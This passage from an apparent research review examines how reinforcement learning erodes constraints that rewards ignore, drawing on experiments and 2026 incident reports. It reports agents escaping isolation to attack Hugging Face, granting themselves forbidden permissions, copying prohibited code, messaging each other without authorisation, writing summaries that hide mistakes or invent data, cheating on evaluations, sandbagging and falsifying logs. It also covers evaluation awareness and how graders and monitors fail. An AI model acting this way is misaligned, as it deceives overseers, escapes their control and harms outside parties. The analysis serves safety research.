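In another experiment, Fu and colleagues varied how much reasoning a model could do and still receive a reward. They continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, cutting off responses at a maximum length and giving truncated responses no reward.

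| Maximum length in training | Prompts with all constraints met | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72 of 420 | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 80 | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 69 | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 71 | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 60 | 39.8% |

With the 1,000-token limit, only short responses could earn the reward, so brevity and reward were positively correlated. With the 8,000-token limit, correct answers that took long reasoning could earn it too. Compliance moved in the direction expected from the covariance rule if long reasoning makes constraints harder to meet, though a difference of 20 prompts is modest evidence.

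Longer reasoning can reduce compliance even without training. When Fu and colleagues made a model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, it met fewer constraints. Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's strict compliance score from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%. Training that lengthens reasoning could therefore weaken compliance even if the reward doesn't depend on the constraint.

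### Does following the constraint cost correct answers?

Fu and colleagues argue that models often sacrifice either correctness or compliance to achieve the other. In the four models they examined, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only correct or only compliant. But the same pattern can appear when correctness and compliance don't conflict. For example, if 40% of responses are correct, 20% are compliant and the two are independent, then 8% are both, 32% are only correct and 12% are only compliant.

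The covariance rule instead requires comparing the success rates of compliant and violating responses. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) published enough data to make this comparison in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. They then sampled 16 responses per prompt on MathIF and on ReasonIF, a benchmark whose constraints apply to the reasoning rather than the whole response.

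| Benchmark | Training | Compliant | Correct, if compliant | Correct, if violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF | Before | 25.0% | 37.6% | 35.3% |
| MathIF | After | 25.3% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| ReasonIF | Before | 23.9% | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| ReasonIF | After | 23.5% | 53.6% | 51.8% |

Violating the constraints brought no consistent advantage, and training left compliance almost unchanged, as the rule predicts when the two success rates are equal.

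However, these rates combine all prompts. Fu and colleagues found that models comply more often on easier problems, which they also solve more often. The combined rates could therefore hide a small drop in accuracy when a model complies on a given problem.

The result also conflicts with the fall in Fu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B run. The two groups used different models and training problems, and Wei and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Their data do not show which difference explains the conflict.

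### Successes that become too rare to sample

An unchanged or higher average can hide a loss on some prompts. After the mathematics training, Wei and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt in IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark. The average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, showed the same pattern (+7.9 and −11.4), as did both models on IFBench. More prompts had either 32 successes or none.

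Suppose a model follows one instruction 80% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training doubles the log-odds of both. The rates become 94% and 0.3%. Their average rises from 42.5% to 47%, but the chance that the model follows the second instruction at least once in 32 attempts falls from 81% to about 8%.

Wei and colleagues call such changes "support reshaping". They can hinder later training, because if a developer then adds a reward for following the second instruction, the algorithm may hardly ever sample a success to reinforce.

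The effect also occurred in the opposite direction. Wei and colleagues rewarded the same starting models for meeting constraints instead of solving mathematics problems. The training data was IFTrain, the dataset on which the *LIFT* run had collapsed into very short responses. The models switched from step-by-step solutions to stating an answer immediately, and solved fewer competition problems in repeated attempts.

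Most of the change came at the first token. After training, "Answer" was the most likely opening on competition problems, although its average probability had been 1.9% in one model and 0.4% in the other before training. When Wei and colleagues forced the trained models to begin as the original models would, or with a step-by-step opening, the models solved more problems in repeated attempts. Training had therefore made them less likely to use an ability they still had. Forcing the new opening on the original models hurt one of them but not the other.

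Short answers probably contain fewer violations, which would explain why training favoured them. Wei and colleagues did not test this, but the *LIFT* run supports it.

A habit can also look stable before it disappears. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 correct mathematics solutions to strengthen step-by-step openings, then trained it on constraints. In the version that kept this habit longest, only 3% of responses to competition problems began with a direct answer after 70 updates, but all of them did after 100.

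Adding mathematics training afterwards only partly repaired the damage. At the start of this second stage, 33.6% of the mathematics prompts had both successes and failures among their 32 responses, but twenty updates later only 1.6% did. The model solved 47.7% of the prompts every time and failed every time on 50.8%, so it could learn almost nothing from further GRPO training on either group.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty protects the unrewarded ability. They trained a model on mathematics and then on constraints, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Small penalties only delayed the loss of mathematical ability. The largest preserved most of it but gave the smallest improvement on constraints. This is more direct evidence than the experiments on mathematics and science, where both abilities could improve together.

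### Random rewards and an existing habit

A reward can also be unrelated to every property of a response. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the reward was based on correct answers.

Training also strengthened the model's existing habit of writing Python code, which it could not run. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to more than 90%. Before training, the model's answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it.

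The increase in code explains only part of the improvement. At those accuracies, raising the share of answers that contain code from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points. Even if every answer contained code, accuracy would reach only 60.9%, about 10 points below the trained model's score.

A random reward has no covariance with any habit, so under the covariance rule the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping. A very common token cannot reach the upper clipping limit but can reach the lower one, so clipping restricts its decreases but not its increases. A rare token can reach both limits. As a result, random increases and decreases no longer cancel, and common tokens become more common.

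Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found some evidence that GRPO favours actions that were already likely before training. In a problem with two equally good actions, GRPO favoured whichever had been more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. With random rewards on mathematics problems, RLOO and a method related to the natural gradient barely changed a Qwen model's performance. GRPO improved it with one random seed and reduced it with another, so a single run can be misleading.

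In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping caused the gains. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They found that clipping made outputs less varied, but accuracy did not reliably rise as variety fell.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that strong models benefit because random rewards mislabel fewer of their responses in harmful ways. However, the expected loss they derive equals the total advantage that correct responses would have received from a correct reward, so correct responses have an expected advantage of zero at any level of ability. The argument can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve on average.

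*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) raises another objection, with evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen common mathematics benchmarks during its initial training. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that an improvement in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training.

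Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Chen and colleagues did see gains in a stronger Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but they report that its base and teacher models also showed contamination on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

For constraints, the increase in the habit matters more than the increase in accuracy. If GRPO tends to amplify common behaviour, a model that complies 99% of the time should come to comply more often, and one that complies 10% of the time less often, even when compliance has no effect on the reward. The evidence for this tendency comes mostly from one family of models, and nobody in this dispute measured compliance with an instruction.

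### Why refusals and format constraints may respond differently

One possible explanation is that training on mathematics exercises only some habits. Every solution has a length, a language and a layout, even if the prompt does not specify them. If longer solutions succeed more often, training makes responses longer, and shared parameters can carry this change over to prompts with a word limit. Ordinary mathematics solutions, however, do not involve refusing harmful requests.

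The experiment with different maximum lengths supports this explanation for length constraints, although the effect was small. Extending it to constraints on commas, capital letters or closing phrases is conjecture. One could test it by breaking down the controlled MathIF runs by type of constraint. If length is responsible, compliance with word limits should fall first.

The lack of harmful requests in training cannot fully explain why refusals changed so little, because the supervised models in Cho and colleagues' comparison also trained on mathematics and became much more harmful. Reinforcement learning may have done less damage because it used the model's own responses, as *RL's Razor* argues, or because the runs that started from well-aligned models changed them so little. The data cannot separate these possibilities.

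Training on mathematics could also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, because the same parameters are used for both. A model that declines to answer a mathematics problem receives no reward, so training makes declining less likely on such problems. If this carried over to harmful requests, harmfulness would rise, as it did in the 32-billion-parameter model. But an instruction-tuned model rarely declines ordinary mathematics problems, so training would have few refusals to penalize. Nobody has tested whether this mechanism caused the rise.

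Another possible explanation is that training amplifies behaviour that is already common. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that prompts moved toward constant success or constant failure, though they did not establish that it was the cause. Under this explanation, a model that usually refuses should refuse more often, but the safest model in Cho and colleagues' study became more harmful.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure compliance. The strict MathIF score magnifies small changes because a response fails if it violates any constraint. If a model meets each of three independent constraints 60% of the time, its strict score is 21.6%. If each rate falls to 55%, the strict score falls to 16.6%, a relative loss of 23%. An average harmfulness score can hide changes, because better responses to some prompts can offset worse responses to others.

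None of these studies measured refusals and format constraints in the same training run. Measuring both in one run, with a model that initially respects both, would remove the differences in models, data and starting rates. If researchers also added harmful requests and format constraints to some of the training prompts, while still rewarding only the task, they could directly compare the rewards of compliant and violating rollouts.

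## What developers and evaluators report from large-scale training

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the reward and usually knew where the loophole was. Developers of the largest models train on a far wider mix of tasks and publish much less about it, often only after something has gone wrong. A report bears on the mechanism if it shows that rollouts that broke a constraint earned reward, or that changing one factor changed the model's behaviour. A report that a finished model breaks rules is consistent with the theory but also with other explanations.

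### Violations that earned reward during training

The most direct account is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then searched millions of rollouts from earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour in the agents' actions and in their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts).

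In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It obtained the original anyway and copied it into its submission. According to OpenAI's public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent had asked itself whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." The submission received the reward, which reinforced the copying.

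Another task required a social media post to show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, changed the time and received the reward. This resembles the earlier example of a task that an agent can solve only by violating a constraint. OpenAI adds that faulty infrastructure and configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every training task has a legitimate solution.

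Both cases bear directly on the mechanism, because OpenAI reports the violation together with the reward. OpenAI also found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that in one of them agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The cause of these increases is less clear. Reinforcement would produce them, but so would a change in the mix of tasks, and the published curves do not separate the two effects. For example, suppose agents violate a constraint in 2% of rollouts on broken tasks and 0.1% on working ones. If broken tasks go from 5% to 20% of rollouts, the overall violation rate rises from about 0.2% to about 0.5%, even though the model has not changed.

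During training, agents also learned to leave messages for one another on tasks where OpenAI had not given them a tool for doing so. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes agents first generalised this behaviour from other tasks, where they were allowed to collaborate. If so, it carried over because the same parameters were trained on both kinds of task. Training without the collaborative tasks would test this explanation, but OpenAI has not reported such a run.

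### Hidden mistakes

OpenAI disclosed six more cases in September 2026. One concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that summer. When a task exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. According to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, some of these summaries contained instructions to conceal mistakes or invent missing data. Such instructions appeared in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 0.27% of those by GPT-6 Astra, a later model.

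OpenAI's explanation is that misleading answers earned higher rewards during training. If so, honesty was an unrewarded constraint that correlated negatively with reward, and the covariance rule predicts that it would erode. The news reports don't include the rewards that honest and misleading answers to the same prompt received, so this remains OpenAI's interpretation. The rate was lower in GPT-6 Astra, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

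Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes another case, in which an agent found the right answer to a question about lakes but could not supply the browser citation the task required. It uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports OpenAI's caution that the six cases are individual examples and do not measure how common such behaviour is.

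### Evaluation awareness in the o3 run

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined part of the reinforcement learning for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, before any safety training. They tested the model on alignment evaluations, which give it opportunities to lie, cheat or deliberately underperform. Over the run, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the reward ignored whether it did so. This result was first published with Apollo Research in 2025.

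The training did not include alignment environments, so the increase must have come from updates on other tasks, through shared parameters. This is evidence that an unrewarded property can change a great deal on prompts the algorithm never sampled, but it does not show which rewarded behaviour caused the change.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's data weigh against several explanations for the increase in reasoning about oversight. The increase also occurred in an environment where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model did not become significantly better at telling real situations from tests when asked, so its habits probably changed more than its abilities. Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout the training environments, so rewarded cheating probably did not cause the increase.

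A more plausible cause is that thinking about how a task will be scored helps a model earn reward. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight, called metagaming, increased on ordinary engineering tasks too. Testing this explanation would require comparing the rewards of rollouts with and without such reasoning on the same prompt.

A model can reason more about oversight without complying less. In one environment, the model answered a private survey and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over the training run, it reasoned more and more about what the environment would reward, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the beginning.

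### Does earlier alignment training last?

OpenAI has reported that models that had already been through safety training reasoned more about the reward process after further capabilities training. It did not investigate this in depth, and the observation is about what the models wrote, so it does not show whether they broke any rules.

There is more data on the reverse order, in which alignment training came after the o3 run. The table compares a late checkpoint from that run with the released model.

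| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Later alignment training therefore did not remove the habit in general. Even for the third test, where the improvement was large, OpenAI is still trying to determine whether the model learned to act well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

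### Behaviour that follows beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasoning affects what a model does. They took checkpoints from the same o3 run and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

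| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader thus had a much larger effect late in training. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. In these, the grader's influence grew over the run, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. This suggests that the larger effect did not arise only because the late checkpoint had absorbed the documents better. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

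This is more direct evidence about the mechanism than the rise in evaluation awareness, because the researchers changed the model's beliefs and measured the effect on its behaviour. It supports Christiano's side of the dispute described in the theory section, at least for this run, since training made the model more responsive to what it believed would earn reward. The measure does not distinguish between valuing reward for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else. A model like this might follow an instruction where it believes the grader checks for compliance and ignore the instruction elsewhere, even if it had never sampled a violation before.

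Højmark and colleagues also summarise evidence from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In Claude Fable 5, internal activations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and the difference grew over training. Steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward, although steering can also lower performance by disrupting the model in other ways.

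### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids.

The cheating made it hard to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable, but the gap illustrates how much credit an outcome reward could give to undetected violations.

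The finding is consistent with constraints eroding during training but does not show that they did, because METR tested a finished model rather than a series of checkpoints. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so some violations may be misunderstandings. OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its system card, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

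METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It approved of OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. If future models appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July attack took place during an evaluation of hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so the evidence about causes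 in training comes from OpenAI alone.

Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Similarly, in OpenAI's figures, the 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Such a task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. These tasks resemble the hard prompt in the running example, where honest attempts almost never earn anything. However, an evaluation does not normally update the weights, so the figures show when the agents resorted to violations but do not show how they acquired the tendency.

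The attack also brought no benefit. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so a simple cheat would have succeeded. Because the agents acted on a mistaken belief, the attack suggests a general tendency more than a specific trick that training had rewarded.

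Even so, training may have reinforced some of the same actions. The research model behind most of the attack had been trained in May and June, when agents were already using the message board and gaining unintended internet access.

Misunderstanding does not explain every case. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI quotes one agent that reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized." Other agents refused to take part.

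Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors point to the scoring. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying an article in Fortune, reports that an agent that admitted failure received the same score as one caught cheating. Under this rule, an agent that expects to fail loses nothing by trying to cheat. This could explain the agents' behaviour if they anticipated the scoring or if training had used the same rule.

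### Instructions to stay within bounds

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and agent software from OpenAI's products instead of its simpler research prompts. The production prompts for coding agents encourage them to stay within bounds.

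The same weights behaved very differently, which is evidence that the model was still sensitive to context after training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the instruction itself, because the software changed along with the prompt and OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. In the *Persona Hierarchy Model* experiment, by contrast, adding a ban after training did not reduce cheating at all.

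In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi discusses an internal OpenAI model that circumvented explicit instructions and restrictions to finish its tasks. The model was built to work autonomously for long periods, and OpenAI took it offline to build new safeguards. Thezvi mentions better memory for instructions as one way to make such incidents rarer, which implies that some violations may happen because the model forgets an instruction during a long task.

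In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns (Financiarul). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This fits the theory that reinforcement learning erodes constraints the reward ignores, but does not test it, because the model may have had this failure before reinforcement learning began.

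Financiarul describes a test in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, much as MacDiarmid and colleagues had found. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment in order to get the answers. This test is more informative about the mechanism because Anthropic controlled what training rewarded.

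### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident mainly to reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its response includes more use of graders that assess both whether and how an agent completed a task. These graders also reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

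The advantages for an impossible task show why this could help. Suppose OpenAI used GRPO with groups of 16, although it has not said which algorithm it uses. If one rollout succeeds by violating the constraint and the other 15 fail, the violating rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, as in the earlier table. If four of those 15 instead stop and report the problem, and the grader gives them full reward, the violating rollout's advantage falls to +1.48. If the grader also detects the violation and gives it no reward, its advantage becomes −0.58.

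The grader has to distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones. On the hard prompt, an honest fix succeeds once in a thousand attempts, so a model that earned full reward for stopping would soon learn to give up. Even for its own evaluation, OpenAI knows only that no model has solved the 198 tasks, so some may be solvable.

OpenAI is also adding reward models for alignment to more of its reinforcement learning, and building environments that teach agents to keep to their permissions on long tasks and distrust unauthorised instructions. It is setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. The new rewards cover some constraints that earlier rewards ignored. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may teach a model only what graders reward in particular settings. Constraints that the new graders do not cover could then remain as likely to erode as before.

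### What the published data leave out

For these runs, OpenAI has published curves showing how often agents cheated. It has not published how often a group of rollouts included one that succeeded while violating a constraint, what advantage that rollout received, or whether a KL penalty applied. Without this information, outsiders cannot distinguish between three explanations for a rise in violations.

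Violations may become more common through luck in exploration, where a rare violation happened to succeed and training reinforced it. Repeated runs from the same starting model should then differ in which violations become common, and violations on a given prompt should increase after one is rewarded there. If reinforcement on some prompts affects others through shared parameters, violations should also increase on prompts where no rollout had yet succeeded by violating the constraint. If agents misunderstand the instruction, clearer wording should remove most violations, and agents should rarely acknowledge in their reasoning that an action is forbidden. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same run.

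Investigators cannot tell from rewards alone which successes were violations, as the limit theorems in the section on shared parameters establish, so they need to inspect the rollouts. According to The Decoder, METR has asked that investigators be able to reproduce the behaviour with the models involved, read complete transcripts and run classifiers over training data to count similar incidents. METR also proposes removing parts of the training data and seeing how the behaviour changes. For instance, removing the collaborative tasks would show whether agents still learn to leave one another messages.
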